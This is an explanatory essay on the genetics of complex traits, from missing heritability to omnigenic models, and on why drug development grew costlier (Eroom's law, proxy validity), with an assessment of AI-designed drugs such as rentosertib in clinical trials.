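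In *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of the heritability for human height* (2010), Jian Yang and colleagues found much of the missing heritability. They examined whether pairs of people with slightly more similar DNA were also more similar in height, using 3,925 unrelated people, rather than trying to identify single variants. Together, 294,831 common variants accounted for 45% of the variation in height. Earlier studies had missed most of the heritability because the variants' individual effects were too small to pass significance tests.

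### Height, with 5.4 million people

Identifying those variants took another twelve years. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies covering 5.4 million people and reanalysed three earlier studies, which makes the field's growth easy to follow.

| Year | People (maximum) | Variants found | Share of the genome near them |
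|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 2014 | 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 2018 | 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 2022 | 5,314,291 | 12,111 | 21.6% |

The 12,111 variants account for 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only 10 to 20% among other groups, who made up about a quarter of the sample. The European-ancestry figure was 16% in the original 2014 study, so studying about 22 times as many people raised the share explained 2.5-fold. The average height of a person's two parents, which costs nothing to collect, predicts height about as well as the variants do. Parental height and the variants together account for about 54% of the variation.

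The returns diminished steeply, as Allen and Greaves would have expected. But in Europeans the search also came to an end, because the regions around the 12,111 variants contain nearly all the heritability that common variants can supply. A bigger study of the same kind would find little more. The broad biology was visible early, since Yengo and colleagues found that the same groups of related genes stood out at every sample size, including the smallest. Adding millions more people mainly helped to identify individual variants and genes.

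Rare variants account for much of the rest. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analysed the complete genomes of 347,630 British people. Averaged over 34 traits, the genomes captured about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. For height, they captured about 80% (0.709 out of 0.882). *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* compares this study with two others that used different methods, and all three put the average heritability at about 30%. According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, both camps accept that the study settles the debate but disagree about how it does so.

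### Does every gene affect every disease?

Even a complete list of the variants linked to a disease would not explain how they contribute to it. More than 80% of the variants that Manolio and colleagues reviewed lie outside the parts of genes that code for protein. Most of them probably affect the switches that control when and where a gene is active, and a switch may act on a gene some distance away. People also inherit neighbouring variants together in blocks, so a study typically links a whole block to the disease without showing which variant in it is responsible. For these reasons, geneticists have not identified the responsible variant or gene in most regions, according to *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*.

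Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height, most by a fraction of a millimetre. They proposed an "omnigenic" hypothesis to explain why so many variants have an effect. Under this hypothesis, a modest number of core genes act directly on a disease, but genes regulate one another through such a dense network that any gene active in the relevant tissue can slightly disturb the core ones. Most heritability then comes from the other, peripheral genes, because there are so many of them.

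Suppose a trait is influenced by ten core genes with an effect of 1 each and ten thousand peripheral genes with an effect of 0.1 each. A gene's contribution to variation depends on the square of its effect, so the core genes contribute 10 units in total. The peripheral genes contribute only 0.01 each, but together they contribute 100 units, or 91% of the whole. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) later turned the idea into a formal model in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*.

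*Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait*, in Quanta Magazine, reports that the paper was immediately controversial, although many geneticists cautiously agreed with it. Critics thought that dividing genes into core and peripheral ones implied a simpler biology than the evidence supports. Healthy people typically carry about 100 mutations that disable a gene, which suggests that the body has many back-up systems. If so, a common disease might not have a small set of core genes, and different combinations of failures might cause it in different patients.

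Later evidence favours a weaker version of the hypothesis. Boyle and colleagues estimated that most 100,000-letter stretches of the genome contain a variant that affects height. Yengo and colleagues found that nearly all the heritability of height due to common variants lies within about a fifth of the genome, often near genes already known to cause disorders of bone growth. That fifth could still include thousands of genes that affect height. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* examines much simpler traits, such as the level of urate in the blood. The expected core genes affected these traits, but so did a huge number of other variants with small effects.

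Thousands of tiny genetic effects are a serious problem for predicting who will fall ill, but they may be a smaller one for finding a useful drug target. A common variant may change a gene's activity by only a few per cent, but a drug can block the gene's product almost completely. Statins, for example, act on a protein whose natural variants change cholesterol only modestly.

### Treatments that did arrive

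Sickle-cell disease has a very simple genetic cause, yet patients waited decades for a treatment aimed at it. In 1949 Linus Pauling and colleagues traced the disease to an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and by 1957 Vernon Ingram had shown that only one of the protein's building blocks was wrong. British and American regulators approved Casgevy, the first gene-editing therapy, for the disease in late 2023.

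Casgevy leaves the faulty letter in place and restarts production of the fetal form of haemoglobin, which the gene BCL11A normally shuts down after birth. Doctors remove a patient's blood-forming stem cells, and technicians use CRISPR to disable a switch for that gene. The patient has chemotherapy to clear out the old cells and then receives the edited ones. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. The list price in the United States is $2.2 million.

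The genome project did contribute to this treatment. Researchers linked BCL11A to fetal haemoglobin in 2007 and 2008 through association studies, which depended on the genome sequence. CRISPR became an editing tool in 2012, and the first American sickle-cell patient received edited cells in 2019. The trials took only about the last five of the 74 years since Pauling's discovery.

The lag was much shorter for PCSK9, a gene whose protein raises cholesterol. In 2003 French researchers found that some mutations in the gene cause very high cholesterol. Helen Hobbs, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues then studied people whose copy of the gene does not work. In 2006 they reported that Black Americans with such mutations had 28% less "bad" cholesterol and 88% less coronary heart disease, with no obvious harm. These people had carried the mutations since birth, so the study was in effect a lifelong trial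 of blocking the protein. Regulators approved two drugs that block it in 2015, and a trial of 27,564 patients confirmed in 2017 that one of them prevents heart attacks and strokes.

In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in *Nature* how general this advantage is. Drug programmes were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to approval when human genetics linked the target gene to the disease. The factor was 3.7 for genes behind rare inherited diseases, where the responsible gene is usually clear. The size of a variant's effect made little difference, which fits the example of statins.

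A factor of 2.6 is large for a field in which drugs had been growing more expensive to develop for decades, but it does not make success likely. If 8% of programmes without genetic support succeeded, about 21% of supported ones would. The comparison may also overstate the benefit, because companies that choose targets with genetic support may be better at other parts of drug development.

### AI models that read DNA

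Since so many variants affect switches, a program that could predict what each switch does would save a lot of laboratory work. Google DeepMind released the best-known attempt, AlphaGenome, in June 2025 and described it in *Nature* in January 2026. The model takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active each gene is in a given tissue and how the cell cuts and joins the gene's RNA copies. To estimate a variant's effect, a researcher runs the model on the DNA with and without the variant and compares the predictions.

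AlphaGenome matched or beat the best earlier models on nearly all of 26 tests of predicting how variants change these measurements. In one example, it correctly predicted that certain mutations found in leukaemia patients switch on a nearby cancer gene by creating a new binding site for a protein. Researchers had needed a long series of experiments to work that out.

It does less well with switches more than 100,000 letters from their gene, and with differences between cell types. DeepMind had also not designed or validated it for predicting traits from a person's whole genome. In 2023 two research groups tested Enformer, an earlier DeepMind model, on the DNA of many individuals. Enformer could tell active genes from quiet ones, but it was often wrong about which of two people had the more active copy of a gene.

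Even a perfect model of this kind would predict only the first step from a variant to a disease. A changed gene alters a cell, and predicting how the whole cell responds is a separate and harder problem. Disease also depends on how the organ responds, the patient's other genes, and years of diet and infection. The model also learned from measurements that large public projects collected over two decades, so it cannot easily replace experiments in cell types that nobody has measured.

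### Data, theory or experiments

For common diseases, missing data explain much of the slow progress in the first fifteen years. Nobody, however clever, could have deduced the 12,111 variants associated with height from the 2000 sequence, because it came from only a few people and the variants' effects are detectable only in very large groups. Sequencing was also unusually easy to speed up. As the neurologist Steven Novella pointed out in a 2010 blog post on Kurzweil's dispute with Myers, the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to read as the first, whereas understanding a complex system gets harder as the work proceeds.

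For many common traits, that shortage has eased, at least for people of European ancestry. Researchers now lack something closer to theory, because they often cannot tell which gene a variant affects, in which cells, or whether a drug should raise or lower the gene's activity. An AI model could help most with these questions. Drugs succeed more often when the genetic cause is clear, which suggests that better answers would be useful.

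Experiments account for most of the delay once the cause is known. Collins recalled that his laboratory and several others spent years and an estimated $50 million looking for the cystic fibrosis gene, which they found in 1989. By 2010, he thought, a good graduate student could do it in a few days. The first drug that works for about 90% of patients, Trikafta, reached the market only in 2019. A faster search for the gene would not have shortened the thirty years between its discovery and the drug.

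PCSK9 gives a rough estimate of the limit. Human trials took about half of the twelve years from gene to approved drug, so if AI had cut the rest to zero, the drugs would have arrived about twice as fast. That gain is useful but far below the tenfold speedup that Amodei forecast for biology as a whole. Some of the trial time might also have been shortened, since it depended on what regulators required and how quickly companies recruited patients.

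In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a severe and often fatal liver enzyme deficiency, with a gene editor made for his own mutation. They and their partners designed, tested and manufactured it in about six months, and regulators let them treat him without a conventional trial. This was possible because they knew which DNA letter was wrong, they could deliver the editor to the liver, and the disease was dangerous enough to justify the risk. Type 2 diabetes has no single letter to correct, and safe drugs for it already exist, so a new treatment would still need large trials.

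## Why drug research grew costlier as its tools improved

The doctors who treated KJ Muldoon had his gene editor ready in six months. Most new drugs take more than a decade to develop and cost over two billion dollars each, counting the cost of failed drugs. Drug companies expected genome sequencing and other tools to make development cheaper, but the cost per drug, which was once far lower, kept rising even as the tools improved enormously.

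### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The cost of each drug therefore rose about 8% a year, and 80 to 100 times over six decades. Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* extended the curve as a joke at Kurzweil's expense and calculated that by 2329 one new drug would cost more than the world's economic output.

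The number of new drugs changed much less than spending did. Munos (2009) examined the roughly 1,200 drugs US regulators had approved since 1950 and found that companies had produced new drugs at an essentially constant rate, despite trying to raise it.

Researchers' tools improved over much of the same period by the amounts below, which *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes from the 2012 paper.

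| Tool | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Making new molecules | About 800 times as many per chemist per year, through the 1980s and 1990s |
| Reading DNA | Over a billion times faster since the 1970s |
| Finding a protein's structure with X-rays | At least 1,000 times less labour than 50 years earlier |
| Testing compounds against a protein | Ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s |

The gain in making molecules came from combinatorial chemistry. Chemists divide a batch of tiny beads into, say, 100 portions, attach a different chemical building block to the beads in each portion, then mix the beads and divide them again. Three rounds take 300 reactions and produce a million different molecules. In high-throughput screening, robots then put each compound into its own small well with a purified protein, and a detector registers whether the compound blocks the protein.

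Companies expected combinatorial chemistry and high-throughput screening together to produce many more drugs. In 2007 David Newman and Gordon Cragg of the US National Cancer Institute reviewed about 25 years of approvals and found only one drug, the cancer treatment sorafenib, that had begun as a wholly new combinatorial compound. GlaxoSmithKline ran 70 high-throughput screens for antibiotics between 1995 and 2001 and got five compounds worth developing further. Many compounds that blocked a bacterial protein in a test well had no effect on live bacteria, often because they could not get inside. Screening had some successes, such as the HIV drug maraviroc, but too few to change the trend toward costlier research.

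### Four proposed causes

Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes in 2012, and only one of them is mainly about biology.

"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" calls one cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if nobody ever tired of the Beatles and every Beatles record were free. Drug companies are in a similar position, because patents expire and a new ulcer or cholesterol drug has to compete with effective older drugs that cost pennies. The company may also have to prove that its drug is better, which takes a larger trial. If the new drug's advantage over the old one is half the old one's advantage over a placebo, the trial needs about four times as many people, because the number needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, as in genetic studies. This cause is economic, though it also pushes companies towards diseases that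 nobody yet knows how to treat.

Regulators have become more cautious as well. After the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, the US Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. Scannell and colleagues argued that later scandals led regulators to add more rules, which they seldom relaxed. Clinical trials now cause more delay than regulators' own reviews. According to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. Clinical trials lengthened from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018.

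The "throw money at it" tendency was managers' habit of adding staff and projects with little evidence that this produced more drugs. They did so because being first to sell a new type of drug was so profitable. If this habit explains much of the rise in spending, some companies could have spent less and discovered just as many drugs.

The biological cause is the "basic research–brute force" bias described in the paper. Researchers had often tested compounds on whole animals without knowing how the compounds worked. By the 1990s, most companies started from a single protein that they believed drove a disease and screened for molecules that acted on it. They overestimated how much this would improve a drug's chances of success in patients. Blocking the protein might not affect the disease, or might cause other harm.

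Scannell and colleagues did not work out how much each cause contributed. They suggested that companies appoint a "Chief Dead Drug Officer" to find out why projects failed. Each cause's share matters a great deal for forecasts about AI, because a better model of biology does not make old drugs worse or regulators less strict.

A fifth explanation, that researchers found the easy drugs first, is closest to Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. Scannell and Bosley were sceptical of this explanation. The argument for it is often circular, because people infer that the remaining drugs are hard to find from the same fall in discoveries per dollar that they are trying to explain. People may also underestimate how difficult the early discoveries were. And a successful ulcer drug makes the next one less valuable without making it harder to discover.

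### Has the decline stopped?

The steep decline probably ended around 2010. Scannell and colleagues had speculated in their 2012 paper that it would not continue, and Molecule's *Dr Jack Scannell Pharma's Evolving Landscape* reports that they were right. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) called their follow-up *Breaking Eroom's Law*.

Drug approvals have risen. The FDA's drug centre approved an average of about 48 new drugs a year from 2021 to 2025, compared with 38 a year since 2007. It approved 46 in 2025, according to FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025*, and between 37 and 55 in each of the four years before, according to SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025*.

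*A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, by the consulting firm Deloitte, estimates that the average cost of developing a drug at large companies, including failures, also rose, from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. The 2024 estimate was $2.23 billion. If these figures are not adjusted for inflation, the cost rose about 2.2-fold over the fifteen years, or roughly 1.5-fold after inflation. Under Eroom's law, it would have risen 3.2-fold after inflation. The comparison is rough because Deloitte's sample grew from 12 companies to 20.

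Other measures are no more encouraging. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a study of the 200 largest drug firms from 2012 to 2023, puts the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion and treats the recent stabilisation as a pause in a long decline. In *Talking About Eroom's Law*, the blogger tlint101 replots the original graph and shows about 0.4 approvals per billion dollars in 2012–2015, with a slight rise afterwards. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that clinical development took 10 years on average in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. Investors' returns have improved, but Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* attributes most of the improvement to the new obesity and diabetes drugs. Without them, the expected return falls from 7.0% to 2.9%.

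The rise in approvals may partly reflect a shift towards easier problems. Half of the 46 drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, according to the FDA. Scannell and Bosley had already noticed an upturn from about 2012 and credited it to rare diseases and certain cancers with simple genetic causes, for which laboratory tests better predict how drugs will work in patients. Genetics seems to have helped more widely, too. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence* reports that about two-thirds of the drugs the FDA approved in 2021 had some genetic evidence supporting their target. But drugs for rare diseases also allow smaller trials and much higher prices, so economics could explain part of the upturn.

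### Better tests or more candidates

Scannell and Bosley modeled how companies choose which drug candidates to develop, to explain how such large improvements in tools could achieve so little.

Each candidate in the model has a score on a proxy, such as a cell test or a mouse experiment, and a score for the outcome that matters, such as whether the drug would do well enough in patients to win approval. The correlation between the two scores is the proxy's predictive validity. At 1, the proxy ranks the candidates perfectly, and at 0 it is useless. The company develops the candidates whose proxy score passes a threshold, and the model calculates what share of them would succeed.

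Across much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased this share more than testing ten times as many candidates. They suspected that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice. When the correlation was very low, even testing thousands of times as many candidates barely increased the share.

Several weak tests are an expensive substitute for one good test. In one example, a tenth of candidates are good enough to succeed. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9, a company screens 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70. Choices based on the single test are also more accurate. An extra test can make choices worse if it mostly repeats what an earlier test measured and poorly predicts how patients will respond.

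Suppose a company tests *N* candidates and develops only the one with the best proxy score. The same assumptions also lead to a simple formula for how much better than average the company should expect that drug to be.

expected gain = *r* × *m*(*N*)

Here *r* is the correlation, and *m*(*N*) is the expected value of the largest of *N* random draws from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The gain is measured in standard deviations of the true outcome. The top-scoring candidate's proxy score is about *m*(*N*) standard deviations above average, but part of that score is luck or reflects something irrelevant to patients, so its true outcome is expected to be only *r* times as far above average.

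For 1,000 candidates *m* is about 3.24, and for 100,000 it is about 4.38. With a correlation of 0.4, the expected gain is 1.30 for 1,000 candidates and 1.75 for 100,000. The company could also reach 1.75 with 1,000 candidates by raising the correlation to 0.54 (0.54 × 3.24).

| Correlation | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 1,000 | Gain, best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
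| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Screening ten candidates with a test that has a correlation of 0.8 works almost as well as screening 1,000 candidates with a test at 0.4. This may be why drug researchers in the mid-twentieth century did so well with crude tools. They tested few compounds and understood little about how those compounds worked, but they often observed the effects directly in patients, which is about as valid as a test can be.

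Scannell and Bosley's explanation of Eroom's law follows from this. On their account, drug research ran out of good tests rather than good molecules. A disease with a good proxy soon gets good drugs, so companies move on to diseases with poor proxies. Because those diseases remain uncured, researchers keep using the poor proxies. Stroke is an extreme case. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* reports that, despite massive investment, researchers have found no evidence that results in animals carry over to patients.

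### Objections to the model

The model's weakest point is that nobody knows *r* for most proxies. To measure it well, researchers would have to give patients many candidate drugs, including ones that did badly in the laboratory, which would be unethical and far too expensive. The candidates that reach trials mostly have high proxy scores, so researchers learn little from them about how well the proxy ranks the rest. Scannell and Bosley accept that estimates will be educated guesses at best. They also hypothesize that the average proxy got worse after 1950, but nobody has shown this directly.

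The model also leaves out prices. A laboratory manager can find out what it costs to test ten times as many compounds, but not what it costs to raise a correlation by 0.1, or whether that is possible. For some diseases, testing a hundred times as many candidates may be cheaper than raising the correlation.

In their main analysis, Scannell and Bosley assumed that both scores follow a normal distribution and that the proxy is equally informative across the whole range. They often, but not always, got similar results with other distributions. The second assumption is most doubtful at the extremes, and a company that tests millions of candidates chooses from the top of the range. A proxy could be a fair guide among ordinary candidates but a bad one among the highest scorers, in which case extra candidates would be worth even less than the formula implies.

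An objection more favourable to AI is that the model treats the starting set of candidates as fixed. An AI system that proposed better molecules on average would add to the gain whatever the correlation is, which would be an advantage over random screening. But the system has to learn from data which molecules are better, and if most of the data come from weak proxies, it will mainly learn to propose molecules that score well on those proxies.

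### What this implies for AI

An AI system that only generates more candidates raises *N*. At a correlation of 0.4, going from 100,000 candidates to 10 million adds about 0.37 to the expected gain, less than the 0.45 added by going from 1,000 to 100,000. The formula also treats candidates as independent, so it greatly overstates the gain from a million slight variations on one design.

Companies have already tried developing more drug candidates. The number of drugs in development worldwide rose about fourfold, from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. Yearly US approvals only about doubled. Chang, in *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, puts a drug's chance of getting from its first human trial to approval at about 10% in 2014 and 8% by 2020. He expects AI to worsen crowding around proven targets at first,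 because cheaper design encourages more companies to pursue them. Companies already have at least 15 antibodies on the market or in trials for PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol.

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review by Shaywitz, Scannell, the chemist Andreas Bender and others, compares equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage of development and finds that better success rates in clinical trials, especially Phase II, would help most (summarised in Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*). If the share of drugs that pass Phase II doubled, a company would need to enter only half as many for each approval and do half the laboratory work behind them. Yet much AI research looks for molecules that bind to a protein, because data on binding are available. Chemists already know of more than a million such molecules, but only a few thousand drugs are on the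 market. Early clinical results fit this concern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies' AI-assisted drugs have done unusually well in Phase I but no better than others in Phase II.

AI tools for designing trials and finding patients could also shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%, according to an estimate cited by OpenAI. A 20% cut would make that phase only 1.25 times as fast.

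A better proxy would help more, and it would also increase the benefit of screening more candidates, because the formula multiplies the two. Going from 1,000 candidates to 100,000 helps twice as much at a correlation of 0.8 as at 0.4. When Amodei suggested that AI might let cells in a dish replace live animals, he was in effect predicting a rise in *r*. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, thinks this will require many new measurements of human biology, since the existing data cover too little of it. But she thinks a model of one disease would be enough if it reliably predicted what will help patients, so researchers don't need a complete model of the body.

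Cholesterol research shows how hard it is to know whether a proxy is good. Decades of statin trials had established that lowering LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, prevents heart attacks, so regulators could approve PCSK9 drugs for lowering LDL without waiting for the large trial of their effect on heart attacks. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, also have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer developed a drug, torcetrapib, that raised HDL by about 70%. In 2006 the company stopped a trial in 15,000 patients because more of those taking the drug were dying than of those not taking it. An AI system that perfectly predicted which molecules raise HDL would only have found more drugs to test on the mistaken assumption that raising HDL prevents heart attacks.

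AI may well find promising proxies faster than people do, perhaps in existing patient records. Proving that a new proxy works still means following patients until the outcome is known, a wait that AI can't shorten when the disease is slow. Later drugs for that disease can then use the proxy to avoid some of the wait. Funding the proof is also a problem because, as Shaywitz points out, a company can patent a molecule and keep most of the profit, whereas a validated proxy also helps its competitors. He suggests that disease foundations, public funders or groups of companies may have to pay for it.

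## AI-designed drugs in human trials

Some drugs found or designed with AI have now spent years in human trials, long enough to work out how much time AI saved. The best documented is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). The disease scars the lungs, and about half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it. Rentosertib's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

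### How Insilico found rentosertib

Insilico's PandaOmics software ranks proteins by how promising they look as drug targets. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team gave the software gene activity and other measurements from the tissue of patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The software combined these with maps of how proteins interact and with the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. The team considered only kinases, which are proteins that switch other proteins on and off, and kept those that were new as targets for the disease and that a small molecule could block.

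A kinase called TNIK ranked first. Biologists already knew that it acts in several pathways involved in scarring, and cancer researchers had studied it for years, but nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF.

Insilico tested its software by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies pursued afterwards. This test is quick, but companies' choices are only a proxy for what helps patients. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, so a program that perfectly predicted the industry's choices would mostly pick targets whose drugs fail.

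A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose structure other researchers had already published. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early molecules bound tightly to TNIK but would have made poor drugs, because they barely dissolved and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Further rounds of design fixed these faults, and the resulting molecule reduced scarring in mice and rats. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that it typically makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

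### Eighteen months out of ten years

Human trials have three stages. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for the first evidence of benefit, and Phase III tests whether the benefit holds in many more patients.

Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* dates the choice of TNIK to 2019. Insilico Medicine (2021) announced the finished candidate in February 2021, about 18 months after the search began. Phase I started a year later, according to Insilico Medicine. The company dosed the first Phase III patient in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The estimated date for the main results in the trial registry is October 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

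| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Target search and molecule design | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 |
| Animal safety tests and other preparation | February 2021 to February 2022 | 12 |
| Phase I and preparation for Phase IIa | February 2022 to June 2023 | 16 |
| Phase IIa | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 |
| Analysis and preparation for Phase III | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
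| Phase III | September 2026 to October 2029 (estimate) | 37 |
| Total | | 122 |

Insilico puts the usual time from starting a project to choosing a candidate at two and a half to four years. At that pace the whole project would have taken 134 to 152 months, so AI shortened it by 9% to 20%, assuming the whole difference is due to AI. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, gives the usual time as three to five years, which would raise the reduction to between 13% and 26%.

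If discovery had taken no time, the project would still have lasted 104 months, making it only 1.17 times as fast.

Insilico took 25 months to get from the end of Phase IIa to the first Phase III dose, longer than the entire discovery stage. During that time it analysed and published its results, planned the next trial and listed its shares in Hong Kong. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company skipped Phase IIb, a larger test of dose and benefit, and went straight to Phase III in China. This saved some time, but the company could have done the same with a drug discovered without AI.

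### How good is the evidence so far?

The Phase IIa trial randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 Chinese sites to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. This capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients on the top dose and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the 17 on placebo, according to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*.

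These groups are very small. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the top dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. A rough calculation from these ranges gives a difference between the groups of about 119 mL, with an interval from just below zero to about 245 mL, so chance could still explain it. The measurement is also noisy. In two patients, lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment.

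AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that made patients stop treatment, and that the quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive". Several other IPF drugs have failed in late trials over the past decade. Rentosertib's Phase III trial, with 320 patients treated for 52 weeks, should show much more clearly whether the drug is safe and effective.

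### The wider record

No drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval by October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics. In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on placebo. AIAIAI.FYI expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

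People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against TYK2, a protein that drug companies were already targeting. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Approval would be good evidence for computer-aided chemistry but would reveal little about whether AI can choose targets.

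GB-0895, an asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines, also has a target that an approved drug already blocks, TSLP. The company used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. Results from two Phase III trials, each planned for 786 people, should be available in late 2028 or early 2029.

Merck and Moderna's cancer vaccine uses AI software to choose which mutations in each patient's tumour to target. Patients also receive an existing cancer drug. In 2026, the companies announced that the vaccine had met its goals in a Phase III trial. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) call it perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI. Transformer, a publication about AI, considers it a "huge stretch" to credit AI with discovering the vaccine, because researchers developed it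 over years with older machine-learning methods.

Other drugs found with AI have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635, a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but it did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Recursion used AI analysis of cell images to find REC-994, a drug for a disease that causes malformed blood vessels in the brain. In a Phase II trial of 62 patients, brain scans suggested that the top dose might be shrinking the lesions. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Rentosertib's lung-capacity result comes from a trial of similar size.

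In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the first systematic count of AI-discovered drugs in human trials, which Dubach discusses in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*. In their sample, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. With so few drugs, the true Phase II success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, a range that includes the usual rate of around 30%. The Phase I range, 68% to 97%, is above industry counts of about 50% but includes the FDA's figure of about 70%.

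### Why Phase II matters most

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, the August 2026 perspective led by Andreas Bender, starts from the lack of results and calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". It adapts the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers to ask why AI is visible everywhere in the industry except in its productivity statistics.

In their model, better success rates in Phase II would help most. As an example, suppose 52% of drugs pass Phase I, 29% pass Phase II and 58% pass Phase III, which are close to industry averages. The table shows how many drugs a company must put into each phase to get one through all three.

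| Change | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Discovery becomes ten times faster | 11.4 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Phase I success rises to 88% | 6.8 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Phase II success doubles to 58% | 5.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

AI-discovered drugs seem to have only one advantage, which is better Phase I results. This reduces only the number of Phase I trials needed per approved drug, and those are the cheapest trials. Doubling the Phase II success rate would halve the number of both Phase I and Phase II trials needed. A higher Phase III success rate would reduce the number of trials at every stage, but it starts from 58%, so it has less room to rise.

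Bender and his co-authors also argue that researchers often test AI models badly. Two models can have the same overall accuracy while one is good at finding the few compounds worth developing and the other at rejecting dangerous ones. Shaywitz explains that Bender and his co-authors want companies to check whether a model changes decisions in a real project. The supplement gives an example of a model that learns the wrong thing. In a set of bitter and non-bitter compounds, the features that best identified the bitter ones were parts of sugar rings. Many bitter plant compounds happen to carry sugars, but the sugars do not adequately explain the taste.

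### Koller on wrong targets and slow feedback

In "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands", Koller (2026) divides drug discovery into finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. AI has advanced most at making the drug. insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype* summarises her complaint as "better keys" for the "wrong locks", meaning better drugs aimed at the wrong mechanisms.

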